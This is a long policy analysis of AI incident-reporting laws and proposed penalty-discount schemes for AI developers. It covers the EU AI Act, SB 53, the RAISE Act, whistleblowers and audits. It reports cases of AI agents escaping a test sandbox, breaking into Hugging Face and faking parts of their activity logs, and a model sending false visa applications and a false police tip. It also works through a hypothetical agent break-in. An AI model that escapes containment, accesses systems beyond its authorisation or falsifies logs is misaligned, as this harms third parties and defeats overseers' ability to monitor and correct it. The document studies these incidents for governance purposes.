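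Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change their models and the software around them. They recommend fresh reviews after major changes, including serious incidents, so a disclosure could trigger an audit. To protect independence, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from more auditing. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the most valuable audits do not exist yet.

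Employees may know things that no log records, such as a manager's decision to leave the hospital out of the report. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90 percent worked for the organization they reported, and at least 90 percent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Half raised it inside the organization first, but at least 83 percent eventually told an outsider.

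Such people are better at exposing a long concealment than a short delay. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which was usually still going on. In the cases with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. Speaking up within a year is fast enough to expose an omission, but too slow to shorten a delay like the four weeks OpenAI took to notify Services Australia.

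Many employees who have relevant information will not report it. In Beri and Baker's random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their report. The sample contains only people who spoke up and succeeded, so an authority cannot use it to estimate how likely an engineer at an AI developer is to come forward.

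A modest chance that an employee will report the hidden break-in still helps deter the omission. If that chance is 20 percent, and independent of the audit's 25 percent chance of finding the break-in, the total chance of discovery is 40 percent. The loss needed to deter the omission then falls from $80 million to $50 million.

The authority would also need enough staff to sort the useful tips from the rest. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, and only 47 whistleblowers received an award that year. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the SEC does, and possibly a larger share because they may be giving up lucrative careers. Most near misses lead to no penalty, so to hear about them the authority would have to pay a fixed sum or rely on whistleblowers' consciences. Conscience appears to have been a motive in at least 87 percent of the 30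 cases.

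## What AI developers must report today and what credit they can earn

By December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 required AI developers to report some of their own failures. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. None of the four laws sets a penalty discount for a developer that comes forward. The White House has demanded reports and three federal agencies have asked for them, but no federal law aimed at AI developers requires them.

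### The four laws

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| What developers must report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
| To whom | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
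| How fast | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect confidential business information | Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law | Broadly follows California | Certain information is exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law |
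| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Set discount for self-reporting | None | None | None | None |

The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show that it complies by other adequate means, according to METR's comparison of the four laws (updated July 2026). The EU rules generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three states.

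Under the Code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures.

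A report in California can be much less detailed. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

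The strictness of a reporting deadline depends on when the period starts as well as how long it lasts. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, but the statute doesn't define that term, as Mondaq pointed out in January 2026. Illinois's starts when the developer learns of the incident, according to Carahsoft, a government technology vendor. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, described New York's as starting once the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, though they wrote before the state finished amending the law. Under that wording, if an engineer notices strange traffic and lawyers take three weeks to decide that it meets the definition, the 72 hours start only after the lawyers decide.

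The state laws also require some reporting before anything goes wrong. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. In California, they must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of California's bill would have made developers publish these assessments, according to a State Assembly analysis. Late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

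The California penalty also leaves out some developers. Anyone who trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but the Attorney General can seek a fine only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A well-funded startup with few customers must therefore report incidents to the state but risks no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* and Carahsoft. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. The audit will check whether a developer followed its published procedures, not whether its models are safe, so it could confirm that a developer has a process for identifying incidents without finding incidents the process missed.

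### Where a report can travel

California's lawmakers exempted incident reports from the state's public-records law because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Starting in 2027, the public will instead get an annual summary with the developers' names removed.

The exemption keeps reports from the public but does not limit how the government uses them. The emergency office and the Attorney General may each pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies or the federal government. They must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity but do not need the developer's consent. Once a federal agency has a copy, federal records law determines whether the public can see it. SB 53 also does not bar the Attorney General from using a report to prove that a developer broke its own published safety framework, which is a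 separate violation with its own fine.

Even if a report is exempt from public-records requests, a court can still order its disclosure to a plaintiff. New York and Illinois do not let individuals sue under their AI laws, but a person harmed by an incident may still have a claim under ordinary liability law, and the report could help prove it.

California comes closest to separating the reviewer from the enforcer, because its emergency office receives the reports and only the Attorney General can sue. But the statute puts no barrier between the two. According to Davis Polk, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer that state's law and enforce parts of it. Illinois sends every incident report directly to its Attorney General, the only official who can seek a fine.

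The laws protect candor in a few ways. A California developer does not break the rule against misleading statements if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which protects a developer that honestly did not know better. Berman and Oberfield write that companies reporting in New York can qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties controlled. This makes a report safer to file but may make it less useful, because a company's lawyers will want to use it to argue about who was at fault.

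California's penalty for lying is weak. In the example of the hidden hospital break-in, hiding the incident was the better financial choice unless discovery would cost the developer at least $80 million. A $1 million fine for a misleading statement would be a very small part of that amount.

### Federal demands and requests

Some general US laws already require developers to disclose certain incidents, but usually to the public or the people affected. CNA explains that a company listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule may soon matter more to AI developers, because Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026. All 50 states also require notice to individuals when a breach exposes certain personal information. If an AI agent copied a delivery company's customer records,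 the agent's developer could not count on disclosing the incident only to a regulator.

The government created a confidential channel for test results in June 2026. An executive order invites developers to give agencies access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, with measures to ensure confidentiality, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Participation is voluntary. The government could find a dangerous capability before the public can use it, but it would miss incidents that happen earlier, during training.

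The White House took a harder line in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. The Super Intelligence Force warned against late reports and declared that notifying the government and repairing harm are not optional. It also expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. A few days later, the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in an interview that the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes the interview, in which he also discussed having independent auditors report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce.

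Hoefer recounts that the task force then assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Michael's department buys AI systems, and earlier in 2026 it moved to drop Anthropic's systems from military work in a dispute over how the department could use them. If reports went to officials who also influence contracts, a developer might fear losing government business more than any fine. Keeping the reports from the public would not reduce this follow-on loss.

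The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on October 16 is more detailed than the White House statement, but it is voluntary. According to The Vanguard USA, it invites developers to share control incidents and near misses, and asks them to preserve the model's weights and its training or testing environment as far as an investigation needs them. Hoefer adds tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports to the list. A developer that did all this would have most of the evidence needed to check a disclosure.

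The agencies do not fine AI developers for losing control of an agent, so they could offer confidentiality in return for a disclosure, but not a smaller penalty. In November, NIST announced plans to examine what information about AI incidents organizations need to share and report, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Congress has considered making reports compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced on July 23, 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department through a confidential channel. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The bill would also override the state laws on incident reporting. But the office receiving the reports would get no power to demand documents, so it could check a developer's account only against what the developer chose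 to hand over. In mid-September, CNA reported that lawmakers were still debating stronger controls.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Companies have proposed their own exchange. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Hugging Face, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on August 4, 2026. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, analyze them together and publish practical advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that the draft puts learning ahead of blame or enforcement, and that no single vendor would control the findings. The plan was open for public comment in August, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026).

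The exchange could be especially useful for near misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, even though other organizations running similar systems need to know how it behaved. He also said that existing channels for reporting software flaws are poorly suited to this information, because a failure in an agent's behavior often has no patch.

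But the exchange cannot give its members legal protection. A private agreement does not stop a prosecutor from demanding a report or a court from ordering a member to produce it for a plaintiff. If a developer shared its lawyers' memo with the other members, the memo would probably lose its privilege. The developer also earns no credit from the Justice Department for telling an industry group, because that does not count as telling the Department.

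SAFE's draft also calls for timely notice to affected organizations. Those organizations may sue once notified, so members would find it easiest to share incidents that stayed inside their own systems.

Developers can also publish incident reports themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models acted without authorization or evaded oversight, along with six new reports. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quotes an analyst who called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that the process was internal and voluntary. Because OpenAI decides what to include, a regulator cannot assume that an incident never happened just because OpenAI didn't report it.

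### What a waiver is worth at current fines

The reporting inequality shows that credit can achieve little when fines are as small as the states'. Suppose again that a developer has a 20 percent chance of being caught and would suffer $10 million in follow-on losses, but the fine is only $1 million. Silence costs it an average of 0.2 × $11 million, or $2.2 million. Even if California waived the whole fine, the developer would lose more by reporting unless confidentiality cut its follow-on losses to $2.2 million, which is 22 percent of the original $10 million.

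| Fine | Average cost of silence | Smallest discount needed with no confidentiality | Share of follow-on losses a developer can bear if it gets a full waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum) | $2.2 million | No discount is enough | 22% |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, repeat violations) | $2.6 million | No discount is enough | 26% |
| $10 million (California's maximum before the late amendments) | $4 million | No discount is enough | 40% |
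| $1.2 billion (the EU's maximum on $40 billion of turnover) | $242 million | 81% | All of them |

Without confidentiality, a full waiver is enough only if the fine is at least $40 million. California's cap applies to each violation, so one incident could lead to several fines, such as for a missed report, a misleading statement and a breach of the developer's own framework. But reaching $40 million would take 40 violations, each fined at the maximum.

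The same arithmetic applies to a developer deciding whether to obey the law. If it reports on time, it pays no fine for failing to report, which leaves it in the same position as a developer with a full waiver. By the first row, then, a developer comparing only average costs would ignore California's reporting duty unless confidentiality prevented at least 78 percent of its follow-on losses. The fine adds little to the other reasons most large companies have to comply, such as employees who would object, investors who would ask questions, and the much greater damage to their reputations if the public learned that they had hidden a deadly failure.

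A discount would do almost as little for a developer that has already missed the deadline. If it reports late and pays the full $1 million penalty, it comes out ahead only if it bears no more than 12 percent of the follow-on losses. Waiving the whole penalty raises that limit to 22 percent. Confidentiality matters far more than leniency in both cases, and SB 53 offers confidentiality but no leniency.

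In the EU, by contrast, a discount of about 81 percent on the maximum fine of $1.2 billion is enough to make reporting worthwhile, even if the developer bears all the follow-on losses, which are small beside the fine. But the Act promises no such discount, and a company decides based on the fine it expects, not the maximum. If it expected a fine of $20 million, even a full waiver would not make reporting worthwhile without confidentiality. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so developers have little basis for guessing how close its fines will come to the maximum.

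### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official of California's emergency office, said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was never meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

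The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three plainly do not cover what OpenAI's agents did. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts only if the event belongs to a class of disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control and broken into another company, but they had not hurt anyone.

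The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is questionable because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The state could still reasonably conclude that the attack did not demonstrate a large enough increase in catastrophic risk. To report an incident of this kind, a developer would have to argue that its model had become more likely to cause a catastrophe, and few companies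 will make that argument voluntarily when officials are willing to read the law more narrowly.

OpenAI had no duty to report, so California could not fine it for staying silent and had no fine under SB 53 to reduce in exchange for a confidential report. A developer in that position with a 20 percent chance of being detected would report only if confidentiality cut its follow-on losses to 20 percent or less of what they would otherwise be.

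SB 53 might not even keep a voluntary report about the Hugging Face attack confidential. Its public-records exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident", and according to the state, the attack was not one. The California Legislature encouraged voluntary reports about models below the frontier threshold, but the statute does not similarly encourage voluntary reports of lesser incidents involving frontier models.

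OpenAI did go public, but its decision is weak evidence of how a developer would behave if nobody suspected it. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and had records of it on its own servers, so the chance of detection was probably well above 20 percent. California's Attorney General has since opened an investigation, so other laws could still lead to a penalty. According to Mission Local, the same duty would not have covered the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

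OpenAI could also limit what outsiders examined. METR and Redwood Research looked at the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A regulator with a mandatory report could have asked what OpenAI knew in May, and the Attorney General still can.

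The EU's rules were broader, and OpenAI notified EU authorities. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach and the five-day reporting period started on July 20, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, the report was due by July 25. The AI Office could not have fined OpenAI for missing that date, because its enforcement powers did not take effect until a week later.

### When the law requires the report

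Developers must report incidents above the threshold, so a scheme that rewards only voluntary disclosures gives them no credit for those reports, however early or complete. For example, if an AI agent disables a safety system at a factory and a worker dies, California requires the developer to report the incident within 15 days.

The Justice Department's policy is more generous, because a developer can still earn credit for disclosing something it must also report to California. But the developer has to disclose the matter to the Department before California forwards the report to federal prosecutors.

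The 24-hour rule for imminent danger could cause more trouble because it requires the developer to tell whichever authority is appropriate, including a law enforcement agency. If that is the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, prosecutors could argue that the developer already had a duty to tell the Department. The developer could answer that it had to report only the danger, not its own misconduct. Until prosecutors or a court settle the point, a developer with the most urgent information cannot be sure of getting credit for reporting it.

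The White House's demand is less likely to have this effect. A press statement that names no statute or penalty probably does not create a legal duty, so a developer that responds should still be able to call its disclosure voluntary. That could change if Michael's process becomes a condition of government contracts.

Voluntary federal guidance could also become binding through state law. California's emergency office can designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules if the document's standards are at least as strict. A developer that opts in then breaks California law if it doesn't follow the document. New York and Illinois have similar arrangements. The October guidance might never qualify, since it makes reporting voluntary. If a later version qualified and also covered near misses, a developer that opted in could have to report near misses it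 had previously been free to withhold.

Even when a report is compulsory, developers can leave out much of the useful information. In the factory case, a developer that files California's four items on the fifteenth day has met its duty. Another that reports on the second day, hands over its logs and amends its account as it learns more has done far more to prevent another death, but SB 53 gives it no extra credit. The EU requires a root-cause analysis from everyone, so it leaves less to the developer's choice.

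The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report many incidents that they can now choose whether to disclose. If escaping a test environment counts as losing control, developers would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face within 72 hours. A developer would then risk a penalty for hiding the attack, but a scheme that credits only voluntary disclosures could no longer reward the developer for reporting it.

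## Designing a credit scheme for AI developers

Current laws give AI developers no set discount for reporting their own failures, but researchers have been proposing rewards since at least 2024. Most proposals involve a safe harbor, which protects an organization from a specific legal consequence if it meets stated conditions. The proposals differ in whom they would protect and from which consequences.

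### The proposals

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers share information about incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities with governments, independent experts and one another. They expected fear of lawsuits to deter some developers, so they suggested a safe harbor from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". Regulators could still punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Three of the ten contributors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from the safe harbor.

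Their phrase allows two readings. Suppose again that a developer's agent breaks into a delivery company's customer database. On a narrow reading, the delivery company could still sue over the break-in but could not base its case on the developer's report. On a broad reading, a developer that reported the break-in would owe nothing for it. A legislature would have to choose between these readings, and the narrow one takes much less from the victim.

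For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggested that each developer pay a bond before joining and get it back in installments as long as it took part in good faith. The bond gives developers something to lose where the law sets no fine. With $10 million of follow-on losses, no confidentiality and a 20 percent chance of detection, the bond would have to be at least $40 million for silence to cost as much as reporting. However, returning the bond in installments weakens the incentive to report. Once a developer has a quarter of its $40 million back, silence costs $8 million on average, compared with $10 million for reporting, so it has no financial reason to report the next incident.

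They also proposed that only developers that contribute information should receive it from others. That would reward a developer for reporting a near miss, but developers outside the scheme would not get warnings they might badly need. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's license, argues for keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public, as aviation does. Making the lessons public would protect more people but remove one reason to join.

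GovAI recommended in September 2026 that policymakers pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. It also recommended mandatory reporting of near misses, independent investigations of serious ones, and follow-up checks on whether developers had fixed the cause. If a developer had to report a near miss anyway, the safe harbor would reward it for reporting quickly and openly.

The safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues recommend covers good-faith safety research and auditing if auditors follow established best practices. It could protect an auditor who discovered the break-in, but it gives the developer no credit for reporting the break-in. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if the developers opt in to certification by government-authorized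 private bodies. That protection would not help in the delivery company's case because no customer misused anything.

The US government came closest to offering credit on November 12, 2026, when the White House task force discussed legal relief for companies that report cyberattacks. Accounts differ on who would get this relief. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes relief for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and says the task force was still working on reporting standards for AI developers. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes relief for companies whose defenses AI had overwhelmed. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says officials wanted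 AI companies to report more and asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months.

Giving relief only to victims could still put pressure on developers. A delivery company that does not fear a fine for weak security is more likely to report a break-in, which raises the developer's chance of detection.

### Credit without a fine

A developer whose incident carries no fine still expects follow-on losses. In the example, reporting costs it $10 million and staying silent costs $2 million on average, so it needs other credit worth at least $8 million. The table lists four forms this credit could take.

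| Credit | Who can grant it | Who may bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use limit | An agency for itself, or a legislature for every authority | The public, if a reckless developer becomes harder to prosecute |
| Protection from private suits | A legislature | Victims, who lose evidence or their whole claim |
| Faster or lighter review of new models | The agency that reviews them | Other developers, if they wait longer, and the public, if reviewers skip tests |
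| Public recognition | An agency, an insurer or a large customer | Buyers, if a careless developer looks safe |

A use limit keeps prosecutors from building a case on the report, but it doesn't protect the developer from lost customers or lawsuits, so the developer still needs the $8 million from another source.

Suppose $3 million of the follow-on losses came from claims by the delivery company and its customers, and $7 million from lost business. Barring the claims would save the developer $3 million at the victims' expense. Protecting only the report, as the EU does with cartel confessions, would cost the victims less but would also be worth less to the developer, because the victims may be able to prove their claims from the logs alone.

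Faster review could be worth far more. If a new model earns $2 million a day, releasing it four days earlier is worth the full $8 million. An agency could easily give too much credit to a developer that earns more than that.

Existing proposals tend to discourage disclosure instead of crediting it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes continuous government examination of leading developers, and an incident report could prompt an extra examination. That makes sense after a break-in, but developers will see it as a drawback of reporting. To offset this, the agency could examine the system that failed and move the developer's unrelated models ahead in the queue, without dropping any tests.

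An agency could also confirm publicly that a developer reported within three days and repaired the fault. This might persuade some customers to stay, but the agency can't confirm the report without revealing that there was an incident. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects insurers to charge less when a developer's systems are easier to evaluate. A candid report helps the insurer evaluate them, but it also reveals a failure, so the premium could go up or down.

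Weil has also argued that courts should award punitive damages for near misses, based on the catastrophe that the developer nearly caused. This would create the missing penalty, but it would also make developers keep quiet unless those that report were exempt. If the damages were $50 million, reporting would cost $60 million, while staying silent would cost $12 million on average. With an exemption, reporting would cost $10 million, less than staying silent.

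### Who should judge the reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. Among other design choices, it discusses whether reports should go to a regulator or to an agency without regulatory powers. Accascina favors a recipient like NASA, which cannot punish the pilots who report to it. He notes that the industry's proposed exchange, SAFE, has no such body and admits governments only as "non-controlling observers".

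A government testing institute could fill this role if it had no enforcement powers. It already employs people who understand AI agents, but it may have little money. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the main US testing center has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

Reviewing incidents is probably affordable. A Mitiga co-founder's estimate of more than 80 incidents in four months implies about 240 a year. If each took two reviewers two weeks, 20 full-time reviewers could handle them all. At $250,000 each, the reviewers would cost $5 million a year, or a third of the US center's budget. Near misses could add many more reports.

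The institute would have its own conflicts of interest. It may rely on developers to give it models voluntarily. If it tested the model before the break-in, a harsh review might also expose its own mistake.

A new investigation board, similar to the one that investigates US aviation accidents, would have no earlier approval of its own to defend. It would be better suited to the independent investigations that GovAI wants, which may take months, than to grading hundreds of small reports quickly. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an agency that could investigate the cause of an incident and order all relevant AI providers to improve their security. An agency that could give such orders would be a regulator, and developers might hesitate to confide in it.

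Licensed private bodies, often called independent verification organizations, could hire specialists more easily. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the FRONTIER Act to attract insurance veterans and former engineers from AI companies. The bill would require the largest developers to retain such an organization to assess how they manage catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

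Weil, a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, objects to letting developers choose and pay their own reviewers. A verifier that needs repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that the government could revoke the licenses of lenient verifiers only if it had the expertise to evaluate their judgments, and with that expertise it would need private verifiers much less.

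Anthropic has pitched a draft bill that would let developers pay evaluators if the payment does not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This does not fully answer Weil, because an evaluator that gives a harsh assessment could collect its fee and still lose next year's contract. ARI's proposal goes further: if enough private verifiers emerge, each developer would eventually have two for each type of risk, one it chooses and one the government assigns. A developer should have no choice in who grades its disclosures, because a better grade directly saves it money.

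Weil would rather have insurers assess developers, because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer would be a poor judge of a disclosure, because it would have to pay the delivery company's claim and would gain if the delivery company never heard about the break-in.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private system. The government's testing institute could grade ordinary reports, hire private specialists itself when it lacks staff, and pass the most serious incidents to a board.

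### One break-in from discovery to decision

Suppose a legislature adopted such a scheme for break-ins by AI agents, with these hypothetical terms:

- The developer must notify the victim and the reviewer within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its agent entered an outside system.
- The penalty for the break-in is $20 million. Timely notice earns a 50 percent discount, and a full report with logs and a root-cause analysis raises it to 90 percent.
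- Hiding a known break-in adds $60 million.
- Investigators may not use the full report against the developer, directly or as a source of leads, unless it contains false statements.
- The discount does not reduce what the developer owes the victim.

On July 12, an agent is taking a security test when its practice system fails to load. It finds the delivery company's real system and breaks in. Hoefer describes a similar cause for Anthropic's visa applications: a practice copy of the form failed to load, so the model used the real one. The case then runs as follows:

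1. **Discovery, July 20.** An engineer finds the agent's commands in the logs. The developer stops the test and preserves the model, the logs and the staff messages.
2. **Notice to the victim, July 21.** The developer phones the delivery company and tells it when the agent entered, what it copied and how to close the gap. SAFE's draft also sets a 72-hour limit for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
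3. **Filing, July 22.** The developer sends the reviewer a short notice and a hash of the logs. On August 5 it adds the full report, which stays sealed from investigators.
4. **Valuation, August 5 to 19.** The reviewer reconstructs the break-in from the logs and checks the account against the delivery company's records. Other developers use the same test software, so the reviewer warns them without naming the source.
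5. **Credit, August 19.** The reviewer grants the 90 percent discount, and the developer pays $2 million. Part of the discount remains provisional until an audit ends.
6. **Verification, by January.** Auditors test the developer's search software with staged incidents and look for other break-ins. They find none.
7. **Publication, January 20.** The reviewer publishes the developer's name, the facts and the discount, but leaves out details that would help an attacker.

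Because the notice is compulsory, the developer cannot withdraw it as it could under the sealed protocol. It can still withhold its root-cause analysis and settle for the 50 percent discount.

Suppose the delivery company and its customers claim $3 million, and publication after the repair costs the developer $2 million in lost business instead of $7 million. Reporting would cost the developer $7 million in total. Staying silent would cost it $18 million on average, because it has a 20 percent chance of being discovered and losing $90 million. The table shows the effect of changing one fact at a time.

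| What changes | Discount | Loss if it reports | Average loss if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | $7 million | $18 million |
| Discovery in December, with no earlier warning | 90% | $9 million | $18.4 million |
| Discovery in December, after staff ignored a July alert | 50% | $17 million | $18.4 million |
| Second break-in caused by the same fault | 50% | $15 million | $18 million |

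**Late discovery.** The claims rise to $5 million because the delivery company's system stayed open to attack for longer. A developer that searched properly and found nothing until December keeps the full discount. If staff ignored an automated alert in July, the 72 hours started with that alert, as they would under the EPA's rule. Otherwise, developers would gain by leaving alerts unread.

The EPA gives no credit for repeat violations. Refusing all credit for the developer's second break-in would raise the cost of reporting it to $25 million, and the developer would be better off hiding it. A 50 percent discount avoids this. The reviewer could also stop similar tests until an outsider has checked the repair, but if the delay costs the developer more than $3 million, hiding the break-in would again be cheaper than reporting it.

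Suppose the report says that the agent copied no customer records, though an engineer knew that it had copied 4,000. The lie could save the developer $3 million in claims, but the developer would lose $90 million if the reviewer found out. Even a 4 percent chance of being caught makes the expected loss larger than the saving, and the reviewer already has the logs. If the engineer had misread the logs, the developer could correct the report and keep its discount.

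These results depend on the chance of detection. A developer that estimates this chance at below about 8 percent would stay silent even with the full discount.

### Whether credit would excuse careless developers

A commenter on the CircleID article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get, especially after the summer's containment failures. People may reasonably object to letting a rich company buy its way out of trouble. But without the discount or the penalty for hiding, the developer in the example would expect to lose $6 million by staying silent, less than the $7 million it would pay for reporting under the scheme.

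The objection is much stronger against a safe harbor that also cancels the victims' claims. The developer would then pay $4 million, and the people whose data its agent copied would bear the other $3 million. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly treats liability for severe harms as the backstop for a developer's other obligations, with no blanket safe harbor.

Credit could also make safeguards seem less worthwhile. Suppose better isolation of the test would cost $1 million and cut the chance of a break-in from 10 to 2 percent. If a reported break-in costs the developer $7 million, isolation saves only $560,000 on average, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. If the developer had to report and pay the full $25 million, isolation would save $2 million on average.

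The authority could correct this by giving a developer that skipped the isolation only a 50 percent discount. Skipping it would then cost $1.5 million on average, compared with $1.14 million for buying it and accepting the remaining risk. A developer that had skipped it would still report, because paying $15 million is better than the $18 million it would expect to lose by staying silent. The authority would have to say in advance which safeguards it expects and update the list as testing methods change. The minimum federal standards that ARI proposes could serve as the list.

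Because there are few AI developers, one of them could supply half of all reports. The reviewer might then hesitate to refuse it credit for fear of losing its best source, and could become as close to it as the FAA's inspector was to Southwest. A duty to give notice reduces this leverage, because the developer cannot lawfully stop reporting. Publishing every grade would also let outsiders see whether one developer always did suspiciously well.

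The same CircleID reader pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane without any report from its pilot. An AI reviewer has no such view, so it also needs victims who report, agents whose traffic identifies their developer, and employees willing to talk.

### A duty with credit or a duty alone

Some advocates would rely on mandatory rules. ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that voluntary disclosure leads to systematic underreporting, and that mandatory reporting would cost much less than continued secrecy.

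A duty to report without a discount can work in the example if the penalty for hiding is large enough. Reporting costs the developer $25 million, so the penalty for hiding has to rise from $60 million to $95 million. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so fines could reach $95 million after 95 days of concealment. With a duty alone, the authority also would not have to value disclosures, and developers would have more reason to pay for safeguards.

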